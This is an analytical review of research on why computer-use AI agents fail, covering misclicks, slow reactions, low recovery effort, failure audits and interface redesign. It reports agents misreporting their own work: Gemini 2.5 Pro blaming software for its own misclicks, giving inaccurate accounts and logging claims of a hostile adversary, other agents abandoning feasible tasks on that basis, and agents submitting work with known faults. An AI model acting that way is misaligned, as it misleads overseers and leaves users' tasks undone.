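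In other cases the agent looks carefully but still misses. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to get a suite at a Paris hotel on a mock travel site, where a moving promotional pop-up covers part of the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the Close button correctly and clicks, but by then the pop-up has moved. If it drifted at 100 pixels a second and the agent took four seconds to respond, the click would land 400 pixels from the button. Better grounding wouldn't help, because the coordinates were correct when the agent took the screenshot.

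This agent did notice that the pop-up was still there, but it said the pop-up "keeps reappearing" when the pop-up had never closed. Based on that explanation, the agent goes back to clicking Close, although the problem is its own delay. Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve screens that move or change continuously like this, so the case shows how agents can fail but not that they often fail this way.

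Agents in the AI Village went further and concluded that their computers were broken. The AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest in which several AI models each have a computer and share a group chat. In 2025, the organisers had the models compete to run the most profitable merchandise shop. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote an account of the competition, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, with corrections by human editors. Gemini complained that a "Publish" button didn't respond and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. It eventually published an appeal for help titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI".

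According to the editors, most of these "bugs" were the model's own mistakes. It tended to misclick or fill in fields wrongly and then attribute the failures to the system, though its command-line tool did once have a real fault. On day 100 of the experiment, an administrator found that the model was misusing the tool that looks up an element's coordinates, which made it click the wrong things. The editors' notes are better evidence than the model's account, which contains several factual errors. For example, the model reported having only a day left to list its T-shirt, but the editors say it uploaded the shirt with five days to spare.

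The correction didn't last. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a later episode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other agents in a week of documenting 26 supposed bugs, until the project's director told them the problems were mainly user error. On another occasion, it tried to click a chat icon that didn't exist and the calculator opened, an incident that became the "chat-to-calculator bug". Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw Claude models accept such reports and stop attempting tasks they could probably have done. Both are outside observers and call their post far from rigorous, but other accounts agree with the general pattern.

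*Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities*, a TIME article (Pillay, 2026), reports that the newer Gemini 3 Pro asked a person to reproduce its bugs. The person couldn't, because the model had caused them itself. The model then recorded in its memory that it had disproved them. *Saving Gemini*, a 2026 AI Village post, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro still logging "irrefutable proof" of a hostile adversary in its computer after running for more than 1,427 hours. The organisers asked the other agents to help it.

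An agent can wrongly blame the software for a missed click because, in a screenshot, a button that ignores a click looks the same as a button that the click missed. This mistake matters because an agent that blames the software has no reason to aim more carefully. Once the explanation is in its memory, it also affects how the agent interprets the next failure.

### How misses add up over a long task

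Agents spend little effort correcting mistakes. *OSWORLD 2.0* divided runs by five models into five-step windows and sorted the activity into 15 categories. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of the total for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Across the models, checking results took 9.8%, compared with 15.5% for locating things on the screen.

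The low figure is unlikely to mean that the agents had few mistakes to correct, since even the best agent completed only about a fifth of the tasks. In some runs, an agent noticed a problem but submitted the work without fixing it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that an action succeeds, and r the chance that the agent notices and repairs a failure. If the actions are independent, the chance of finishing n of them with no unrepaired failure is

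P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

The table uses p = 95%. Thirty actions is about the average for the original OSWorld, and 318 is Claude Opus 4.7's average on *OSWORLD 2.0*.

| Share of misses noticed and repaired | All well after 30 actions | All well after 318 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | About 1 in 12 million |
| 50% | 47% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 86% | 20% |
| 99% | 99% | 85% |

For an agent that clicks with 95% accuracy, catching 90% of misses has the same effect as raising accuracy to 99.5%. On a short task, that turns an unreliable agent into a fairly good one. On a long task, the agent has to catch about 99% of its misses to do equally well.

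The model is crude, partly because only about 27% of actions in the *OSWORLD 2.0* runs were clicks, which would mean around 87 clicks out of 318 actions. If only clicks could fail, repairing 90% of the misses would give a 65% chance of success, and repairing none would give about 1%. Some misses are also harmless, while others, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be repaired.

It is also doubtful that misses are independent. They probably cluster on difficult controls, so an agent that misses an icon once is likely to miss it again, and a retry helps less than the formula predicts. But if misses are concentrated in a few tasks, more tasks will have none, and overall success will be higher than the formula predicts.

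The formula can also be used to estimate the failure rate per step from the share of tasks completed. If every unrepaired failure ruins the task, an agent that completes 85% of 30-step tasks has an unrepaired failure rate of about 0.5% per step. At that rate, it would complete about 18% of 318-step tasks. The best agent on *OSWORLD 2.0* completed 20.6%. The match is probably partly luck, because the longer tasks also demand more at each step. Still, an agent that completes most short tasks can fail most long ones even if its failure rate per step stays the same.

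### Ways to catch a failed action

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a paper on how agents recover from errors, reproduces the prompt for an open model called EvoCUA-32B. It includes instructions to wait and take another screenshot if a program doesn't open, and to adjust the cursor so that its tip falls on the target if a click still seems to have failed. This advice is sensible but only applies once the model has detected the failure.

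Other methods make the agent compare the expected result with the actual one at every step. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) describes a mobile app agent that writes down the change it expects from each action. At the next step, it has to state whether the previous action succeeded. If the screen hasn't changed, the agent works out why, locates the target again and tries a corrected action. Writing the prediction first should make the agent less likely to mistake an unexpected change for success.

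*EchoPath* (2026) uses a separate verifier model to check whether an action worked by comparing the screenshots from before and after it. The verifier labels the result as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. "Pending" means a program is still working, so the agent doesn't have to treat every delay as a failure. If the screen hasn't changed and shows no sign of work in progress, the label should be "blocked". An icon showing that a program is running isn't enough to label the action a success.

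Small changes are easy to overlook in a full screenshot, so the system in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) draws numbered red boxes around the regions that changed. The boxes could draw attention to a single character in a title bar. The system first describes the changes, then judges whether the action achieved its goal. But the prompt for the second stage tells the model to treat the description as the absolute truth, so an error in the description is likely to carry over into the judgment.

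A critic can also examine a whole run after it has failed. The critic in *CUADebug* picks out suspicious steps, looks at the screenshots from before and after each, and identifies the earliest mistake and a correction. *CUADebug* replayed failed OSWorld runs up to a certain point and then let the agent continue. The agent completed 13.89% of the tasks with only the history of the run and 29.90% with the critic's diagnosis. In a separate experiment with continual re-runs, success rose from 12.2% to 25.86%, and human diagnoses raised it to 29.21%.

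The critic's diagnoses gave most of the benefit of a human diagnosis, even though they were often wrong. On runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, its best version identified both the exact step and type of error only 19.6% of the time, but came within two steps of the error in 47.6% of cases. A roughly correct warning may be enough to make an agent try something else. The re-runs could also use extra visual tools, including one that predicts the target's coordinates, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole gain. The critic also started from the fact that the run had failed, which a working agent has to detect for itself.

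A critic may be unnecessary for the simplest failures. Dong and colleagues propose a program that scans a run for repeated actions with no change between consecutive screenshots. It needs no model, so it takes almost no compute, and it would presumably have flagged the "ALL RESULTS" run long before the 27th click. They haven't tested its accuracy, and warn that it could raise false alarms while a page is loading. It would also miss the moving pop-up, since that screen changes constantly. "No change" is also hard to define. If every pixel has to match, a blinking cursor counts as a change even when the action did nothing, but a looser rule may ignore a newly ticked box.

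### Watching between actions

All of these methods still depend on occasional screenshots. Li and Shi's system instead samples the screen about three times a second and saves up to five frames per step if enough has changed. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short note at each step about what is new. The notes stay in the model's history after the images are removed. None of this requires retraining the model.

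Li and Shi tested the system on 100 browser tasks that an agent can't reliably solve from ordinary screenshots, such as responding to messages that vanish, following a meeting or answering a phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% to 82%, GPT-5.4 from 37% to 57%, and Fara-7B, a small open model, from 17% to 34%. Two further runs with Sonnet gave 78% and 76%, so the 82% slightly overstates its performance. Token use fell by 15% to 50% for the commercial models with reported figures, because the agents needed about half as many steps.

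Little of the gain came from the extra frames. For Sonnet, a more structured prompt added 19 points, while the extra frames added only 1 point before the model wrote notes about them. Transcribed speech added 6 points and the notes another 18. When the model wrote notes that were then deleted, it scored 74%. This suggests that putting a change into words helps even if the model never sees the words again, though this part of the effect wasn't statistically significant.

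These results don't show how much continuous observation would help with ordinary office work. Li and Shi designed the tasks to require it, and many depend on sound. The structured prompt also included a list of the elements on the page, which makes both clicking and checking easier. On 50 tasks with static pages, the system raised the number correct from 43 to 50, although it captured only seven extra frames in total.

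Extra frames can lower an agent's score. With Gemini 3 Flash, the full system raised the score from 36% to 45%, but without the extra frames it reached 57%. Li and Shi found that additional images made this model's actions less accurate, whatever the images showed. The system also skips a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed. On a 1920×1080 screen, 1% is the area of a 144×144-pixel square, so a tick in a checkbox or a mark in a title bar wouldn't trigger an extra frame, and the agent would have to spot it in the regular screenshot.

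It also wouldn't fix the moving pop-up. Browser games were the only kind of task where the system consistently made agents worse, because processing the extra observations slowed them down. An agent that sees every position of the pop-up can still click too late. *OSWORLD 2.0* suggests an agent that watches continuously and can act at any moment, without completing a full cycle of looking and reasoning before each click.

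## How much of today's failure comes from misclicking?

Estimates of how many failures involve misclicking range from 7% to more than 75%, partly because researchers count different things. A run can contain a missed click and still fail for another reason. Suppose 75 of 100 failed runs contain a missed click, and in 60 of those the agent also misread its instructions. Perfect clicking would then prevent at most 15 of the 100 failures.

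The estimates also cover different models and tasks, and some of the agents could write code instead of clicking.

### Early estimates put clicking first

The highest figure comes from the original 2024 OSWorld paper, in which Xie, Zhang and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. This is the share of failed runs in which inaccurate clicks occurred, although people often quote it as the share of failures that poor grounding causes. The researchers still considered clicking a serious weakness, because the agents often described the right steps in their code comments and then clicked in the wrong place.

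The figure is believable for its time, since even GPT-4o, a later model, found fewer than 1% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. But Pillai and colleagues note that the best agent on OSWorld completed only 12% of the tasks, while people completed 72%. An agent that fails that often probably has several weaknesses.

A year later, Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalGAIA*, also found that execution was the main problem. Their 276 tasks chain together look-ups in different apps, and most of the systems they tested ran on an Android emulator. They sorted failures into five classes, including gaps in knowledge, faulty planning and misread screens. Operational errors were the largest class for every system, at 19% to 30% of failures, even with models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In these errors, the agent reads the screen correctly but carries out the action imprecisely.

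Those percentages seem to be shares of all runs, including successful ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the researchers' own system, operational errors came to 20.0% and misread screens to 3.3%. If none of the five error classes was larger than 20.0%, they add up to less than 100%. That system failed about 51% of tasks on its first attempt, so operational errors would make up roughly 40% of its failures.

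However, many of these errors weren't misclicks in the usual sense. They include cases where a pop-up appeared while the model was still processing. The researchers' own system also doesn't predict coordinates. It picks an element by its identifier from Android's list of on-screen elements, and software works out where to tap. Under the same planner, replacing a screenshot-only executor with one that works this way reduced operational errors from 25.6% to 20.0%, so nearly four-fifths of them remained even when the model no longer had to predict coordinates.

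### Most failed runs contain several mistakes

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, looked for four kinds of failure in runs by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A judge model gave each run every label for which it could see direct evidence. On 316 OSWorld tasks, the results were:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished | 82.6% |
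| Visual state misunderstanding | It misreads the screen, for example by thinking a menu is open | 73.1% |
| Hidden operation blindness | It doesn't find a command that sits inside a menu or needs a shortcut | 67.1% |
| Grounding error | It intends the right target but misses it | 27.5% |

The shares add up to 250%, so the average run had about 2.5 kinds of failure. Grounding errors appeared in more than a quarter of the runs but made up only 11% of the labels. The definition of a grounding error is also strict, because the judge had to choose another label if the agent aimed at the wrong control and hit it.

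One run shows why it is hard to say how much failure comes from misclicking. The agent had to play a video stream in VLC, a media player. It found the right dialog, missed the Play button and then assumed the task was done. Either a more accurate click or checking the result would have saved the run, so a study that allows only one cause per run has to leave one out.

As in *NaturalGAIA*, the percentages appear to cover all tasks, not just the failed ones. On WebForge, a benchmark of browser tasks, the agent completed one of the 50 tasks tested. The researchers report a grounding error rate of 70.0%, which is exactly 35 of the 50 tasks but not a whole number of the 49 failures. If the OSWorld percentage also covers all tasks, 87 runs contained a grounding error. The agent failed about 258 tasks, so grounding errors appeared in at most 34% of its failures.

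The model was the same on both benchmarks, so the difference between 27.5% on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge comes from the tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute it to web pages having many small targets close together. Hidden operations fall from 67.1% on OSWorld to 8.0% on WebForge because web pages usually keep their controls visible.

The same study suggests that the number of misses is a poor measure of how much they hurt performance. When the researchers gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks, grounding errors on OSWorld rose from 27.5% to 36.1%, but the agent completed slightly more tasks, 20.4% instead of 18.3%. The screenshots seem to have distracted the agent when it chose where to click, but helped it understand what to do.

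### An audit of 150 failed runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues took the opposite approach and assigned each failure a single cause. They collected 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. A project called AgentRewardBench had released the web runs.

They first checked whether the agents had really failed. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its answer. Another seven tasks were broken, including one that required the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery. So 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. Five more runs had too little evidence to judge, which left 122 genuine failures.

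| Main cause | Runs | Share of genuine failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Going round in circles without finding another plan | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violating the task's instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Clicking the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Using a tool wrongly, or needing an action it doesn't offer | 6 | 4.9% |
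| Planning around a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checking the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

Planning errors of all kinds account for 43 runs and grounding errors for nine. This is the lowest published estimate of the share of failures caused by misclicking, and it depends heavily on the rule that the cause is the earliest failure that makes the run unsuccessful.

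A missed click doesn't make a run fail if the agent can click again. So if an agent misses a button, sees no change and clicks the same spot 20 more times, the failure counts as repetition under the rule. That is reasonable, but better aim would also have prevented it. Dong and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 repeated-action failures began with a missed click. If all of them did, missed clicks would have contributed to 45 failures, or 37%.

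The count of nine is also uncertain because the sample is small. The Wilson interval, a standard formula the researchers use to estimate the margin of error on their wrong verdicts, gives a range of about 4% to 13% for nine runs out of 122.

Deciding on the cause adds further uncertainty. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every run separately. The usual measure of agreement between them is

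κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is how often they agreed and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges reached 0.71 on whether a failure was genuine but only 0.41 on its cause. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed, and a majority vote settled the remaining disputes. For the other 46 runs, the final label is simply what the two models agreed on. With only nine grounding errors in total, a handful of different judgements would change the share noticeably.

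The agents are also fairly old, since 62% of the runs come from AgentRewardBench, which dates from 2025. Older agents should click worse than current ones, which makes the low count more surprising. But they also planned worse, so they had more chances to fail for other reasons. The audit therefore can't show what share of a current model's failures comes from clicking. It does show that even in older runs, people who look for one main cause of failure usually choose something other than misclicking.

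### Long tasks shift the blame

*OSWORLD 2.0*, published a month earlier, makes the strongest claim that clicking isn't the main problem. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% of the 108 long workflows in the new benchmark, which was the best result when the benchmark launched. It still earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The researchers conclude that agents fail mainly because they lose track of the task, rather than because they struggle with basic GUI control or coding.

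The benchmark's design makes that easy to do. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, drawing on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The agent uses ordinary desktop programs and 31 websites hosted by the researchers. Dates, amounts and earlier messages are consistent across these programs and sites, so the agent may have to find an employee number in an old expense report. In some tasks, it has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

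The researchers read through runs by all the models and describe five recurring ways in which they failed:

- **Missing information.** In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and it carries on with the old ones.
- **Acting too late.** The agent clicks where a moving pop-up used to be.
- **Lacking knowledge of the field.** The agent builds a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, that looks right but has the wrong dimensions.
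- **Not checking or correcting work.** It submits an expense claim with wrong fields and missing documents.
- **Forgetting.** Details it found early in the task have disappeared by the time it needs them.

Only the pop-up involves a click that lands in the wrong place, and there the model had located the button correctly.

The researchers also examined runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open model MiniMax M3 to find out which challenges stop agents. They counted a challenge as the obstacle only if the agent reached it and failed because of it. All three models were weak at tasks that depend on information the instructions don't state, such as keeping track of many items or choosing between conflicting records.

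This is good evidence about where long tasks go wrong, but it doesn't show what percentage of failures come from misclicks. The researchers identified the five failure modes by reading through runs, and they didn't count how many failures belong to each. Agents could also avoid much of the clicking. GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, file operations and direct calls to software. Opus 4.7 split its effort more evenly, with about 37% on this kind of work and 37% on the graphical interface.

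The drop in success on longer tasks also has more than one possible cause. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. This pattern is consistent with an agent gradually losing track of its task, but a constant rate of uncorrected misclicks would also produce it.

Some of the benchmark's results suggest that vision and precise control still matter. The researchers mark 45 of the 108 tasks as requiring visual-spatial precision. Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% partial credit on these, about 5 points below its overall average, while GPT-5.5 earned 51.2%, slightly above its average. Even Opus's 5-point shortfall can't all be due to clicking, because the category includes getting shapes and layouts right, as in the FreeCAD task.

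Agents' failures on tasks that people find easy are a better sign of trouble. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. A task counts as easy if five models average more than 70% partial credit on it, and as hard if they average less than 30%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the need to react quickly or to check an image or video by eye. These percentages could come from as few as nine tasks, so they are weak evidence, and the suggested causes have more to do with timing and visual checking than with clicking accurately.

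### Clicking skill and task success

A study of individual steps gives a clearer view of clicking itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. A judge model then decided which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the step made progress. The table shows the results for six models. (Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Qwen are open models.)

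| Model | Clicks that make progress | Drags and moves | Keyboard steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 32.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

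A click can fail to make progress because it misses its target or because the agent chose the wrong target. The keyboard column helps separate these causes, since a keystroke has no coordinates to get wrong. If a model's main problem is aim, its clicks should do much worse than its keystrokes. Opus 4.8 does almost equally well with both, and GPT-5.6 Sol does better with clicks. MiniMax M3 makes progress with 78.2% of its keyboard steps but only half that share of its clicks. Wang and colleagues show it trying to close a window and missing the X.

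The comparison is rough because agents type and click for different purposes, and a missed click can send later text to the wrong field. The judge model is also less reliable at judging progress than at judging whether a subgoal is complete. On a combined accuracy score for progress, it reached 74.7, while people reached 94.1. But the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as MiniMax M3's.

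Better clicking doesn't necessarily lead to many more completed tasks. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the share of clicks that made progress rose by 6 points and the share of drags that did rose by 33 points, but the share of tasks completed rose by only 1 point. Qwen 3.8 27B clicks more than twice as well as MiniMax M3 but completes only slightly more tasks, and Kimi K3 completes more tasks than Qwen despite clicking far worse.

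Strong models may complete tasks despite misses because they try again. Weaker models can do this too, but they take more steps. MiniMax M3 averaged 21.2 steps to complete a subgoal, compared with 6.7 for Opus 4.8. Poor clicking may therefore make a task much slower and more expensive without causing it to fail.

Some apparent bad aim is really a scaling mistake, which either the model or the harness can make. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, analyzed 168 runs and found that the model gave coordinates on the wrong scale in 39 of them (23%). The instructions gave the screen size as 1920×1080, but the model clicked as if it were another size, such as 1280×720.

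All 39 runs came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.7-plus, MiniMax M3 and Qwen-CUA. Since MiniMax M3 is included, a similar mismatch could explain part of its poor result on *OSWorld-Pro*, though nobody seems to have tested this. The 23% is a rough figure because each model ran each task only once.

### When agents have to use the mouse

Clicking looks less important in *OSWorld 2.0* because agents can use code. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents only screenshots and, on desktop computers, prohibits shell commands and clipboard shortcuts. It has 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. People need about 68 steps on average to complete a task.

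| | Linux | Windows | macOS | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 72.6% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 81.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 18.8% |

In their November 2026 benchmark, Shen and colleagues list visual grounding among the four most frequent groups of errors. In these errors, agents click a neighbouring control or misread a crowded document. The other groups are losing track of information, failing to save or confirm work, and mishandling dialogs and delays. They give no counts for any group, so the benchmark doesn't show what share of failures comes from misclicking.

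The success rates still limit how many failures misclicks could have caused. Gemini 4 Argon failed only two of the 48 Linux tasks, so misclicks caused at most two failures there. Its clicking was good enough for fairly long tasks on a familiar kind of screen. On iOS it failed 39 of 48, so misclicks could have caused many more. But an agent can also fail on a phone because it doesn't know how picker wheels, on-screen keyboards and phone gestures work.

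Many known failures are unrelated to click accuracy. In a banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel task, a different agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

### A plausible share

No study has measured what share of current models' failures would disappear if they never misclicked. For the strongest models on desktop tasks, 5% to 10% is a reasonable guess. The audit's 7% fits that range, although it comes from older agents and excludes misses that led to repeated actions. Claude Opus 4.8's clicks are about as productive as its keystrokes, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives plenty of other explanations for failure. A share above 20% would be hard to reconcile with those results.

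The range is wider for weaker models. Grounding errors made up 11% of GPT-5.4-mini's labels on OSWorld and appeared in up to 34% of its failures, so better clicking alone would probably prevent between 11% and 34% of those failures. The share could be higher for models that have particular trouble with the mouse or use the wrong coordinate scale.

The share of failures caused by misclicks also means little without the overall failure rate. If an agent fails a fraction F of its tasks, and misclicks cause a fraction g of those failures, then failures caused by misclicks account for F × g of all tasks.

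| Agent and tasks | Tasks failed | Assumed share due to misclicks | Tasks lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, OSWorld-Verified | About 15% | 5–10% | About 1 |
| Strong model, *OSWorld 2.0* | About 79% | 5–10% | 4–8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OSWorld | About 82% | 11–34% | 9–28 |

Using the same share of failures from misclicks for both benchmarks is a simplification. Long workflows give agents more chances to misclick, but also more chances to forget an instruction first. Crowded web pages, phone screens or sliders would raise the share, and letting agents write code would lower it. *ComponentBench* (2026), with 2,910 tasks on 97 types of web control, found that performance also depends on how the agent receives the page. An agent that gets a list of named elements can still fail on a date picker, but it is less likely to fail by missing a button.

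The share of failures caused by misclicks could also rise as agents improve in other ways. Suppose a strong model fails 80 tasks in 100, eight of them because of misclicks. If training halves the other 72 failures but doesn't change how accurately the model clicks, misclicks will cause eight of the remaining 44 failures, and their share will rise from 10% to 18%.

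## Is the design of the interface to blame?

An agent that misses a small icon may hit the same control when it is larger and has a text label, so part of the fault may lie outside the model. The application's controls may be hard for agents to recognise or use. Or the harness may present a usable application badly, for example by making the model give coordinates when it could choose from a list of buttons. An agent's developers can change the harness themselves, but they depend on the application's makers to redesign the application.

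### One word processor, two designs

*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the first claim with UI-Verse, a collection of versions of one word processor built for the study. Every version has the same 63 functions, such as inserting a table or checking spelling. The baseline design follows interface specialist Jakob Nielsen's ten usability principles for people. The revised designs add either one or all four of the paper's rules for agents.

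The researchers tested three agents, allowing up to 30 steps per task. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general vision model, and OpenCUA-7B is a model trained for computer use. Agent-S3 splits the work between a planner (GPT-5.4-mini) and a grounder (UI-TARS-7B). The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with the baseline design and with the revised one. The baselines differ from row to row because each rule had its own tasks.

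| Rule | Example of the change | Qwen3-VL | OpenCUA | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make states visible | Larger buttons, with labels that show without hovering | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| Keep layouts and controls consistent | Buttons for rotating and moving an image, instead of dragging it | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| Give clear steps forward and back | A direct way to return to the previous state | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
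| Provide documentation and skills | Written procedures that the agent can look up and follow | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
| All four | | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

With all four rules in place, the agents also worked faster. Agent-S3's average time per task halved, from 280 to 140 seconds, probably because it spent less time stuck.

A judge model sorted the failed runs into errors of perception, grounding and reasoning. Making states visible mainly reduced grounding errors, which fell from 42% to 12% of Agent-S3's runs. Reasoning errors rose from 25% to 37% of its runs, and also rose for the other two agents. One would expect this rise if an agent gets past a button it used to miss and then fails at a later, harder part of the task.

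The other three rules mostly reduced reasoning errors. For Agent-S3, these fell from 28% to 18% with consistent layouts, from 33% to 17% with clear steps, and from 30% to 12% with documentation. Qwen3-VL was an exception. Clear steps raised its success rate by 20 points, but its reasoning errors stayed at about a tenth of runs, so the gain came from fewer perception and grounding errors.

When people classified the failures, they blamed grounding less often than the judge model did, but they also found that making states visible reduced grounding failures by a similar amount, from 33% of runs to 11%.

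### How much of the gain comes from design?

These are large gains for agents whose models didn't change, but a redesign would probably help less with ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues wrote each task to depend on a part of the interface they had altered. If a quarter of someone's real tasks involve such a part, a 40-point gain on those tasks would raise overall success by only 10 points.

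The agents were also fairly weak. Larger buttons should matter less to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which already hits most small targets. A stronger model could still benefit from clearer steps or a more consistent layout, but these changes would have fewer failures to prevent.

The documentation rule raises a different problem, because it gives the agent instructions as well as a better interface. Instructions can help a great deal even when the interface stays the same. In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a web platform for managing sales and customer records. In one experiment, without changing the interface, they gave agents short written plans based on how people had done similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, working from screenshots, improved from about 33% to 47% on tasks where it had a plan for a similar task but not the same one.

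We can therefore learn little about design alone from the documentation row or the combined result. But the other three rules supply no procedures, and each still raised success by 10 to 27 points, so design clearly mattered for these agents on these tasks. The 27-point gain is the least certain, because Agent-S3's results varied widely between runs.

It is less clear that the new designs have no drawbacks for people. Four volunteer researchers compared six screenshots of the old interface with six of the new one, and mostly rated them equal for looks, fluency, layout and usability. But they didn't do the tasks themselves, so the study doesn't show that people can work as quickly with the new designs. Permanent labels and larger buttons also take up space, which would be harder to find in AutoCAD than in a simple word processor.

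In *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated the redesign. A coding model wrote 52 small web applications, a computer-use agent tried 30 tasks on each, and the coding model revised the applications after seeing where the agent had failed. Plainer styling, stronger contrast and simpler layouts all helped, even though the agent itself stayed the same. But the revisions also added functions missing from the first versions, so part of the overall improvement came from tasks that had previously been impossible.

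### Dark themes, pop-ups and changed resolutions

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenApps* that many design changes affect different agents in different ways, whereas a design that was simply bad for agents should cause trouble for most of them. They built six simple applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose colours, fonts and content they could vary. Seven agents then attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs.

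Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, completed 63% of the tasks in the version of the applications where it did best and 4% in the version where it did worst. Stronger models varied less on average but still varied on particular tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message, for example, ranged from 20% to 75%. A dark theme lowered the score of UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, but the other agents didn't show the same pattern. Translating the content into German made some agents better and others worse.

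A larger button may help nearly every agent, but no single colour scheme or wording suits them all. Where the effect of a design choice depends so much on the model, the problem is a mismatch between the interface and the model, and changing either could fix it.

Some trouble comes from events on the screen rather than from any one application's design. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of everyday disturbance to OSWorld's tasks. Without disturbances, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent tested, completed 24.2% of the tasks. Its score fell to 10.3% with pop-ups and 11.7% after a change of screen resolution. Subtitles and stray marks had little effect, with scores of about 23%.

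In the runs the researchers examined, the agent clicked on pop-ups even when they didn't cover its target, and it missed the controls it was aiming for after the resolution changed. The agents had only 10 steps per task, so each unnecessary click used a tenth of them, and a higher limit might have reduced the effect of pop-ups. The general-purpose models in the test were also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only about 5% and 4% of the undisturbed tasks, so their scores had little room to fall.

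Sun and colleagues then built an improved agent, trained partly on disturbed screens and assisted by a second model that describes what has changed. It completed 21.5% of the tasks with pop-ups, but only 12.5% after a change of resolution. The two disturbances evidently need different remedies. Changing the resolution alters the size and position of an application's controls in the screenshot, but not the application's functions. An agent's performance may therefore depend on how the harness prepares the screenshot and converts the model's answer back into a click. *Tactile*, for instance, describes mixing up screenshot pixels, scaled pixels and screen positions as a common failure, so its harness puts every position into one coordinate system.

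### Coordinates or element numbers?

The clearest support for the second claim, that the harness presents the screen badly, comes from a task in Salesforce. An agent had to move the item "Case" into a list by clicking an arrow button labelled "Add". Working from a screenshot, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the point (378, 693), which was on the word "Add" instead of the arrow. Dai and colleagues also ran the same model with a harness that numbered the page's elements and described them in text, and it correctly chose the button, element 121. The model could identify the right button and went wrong only when it had to supply a position.

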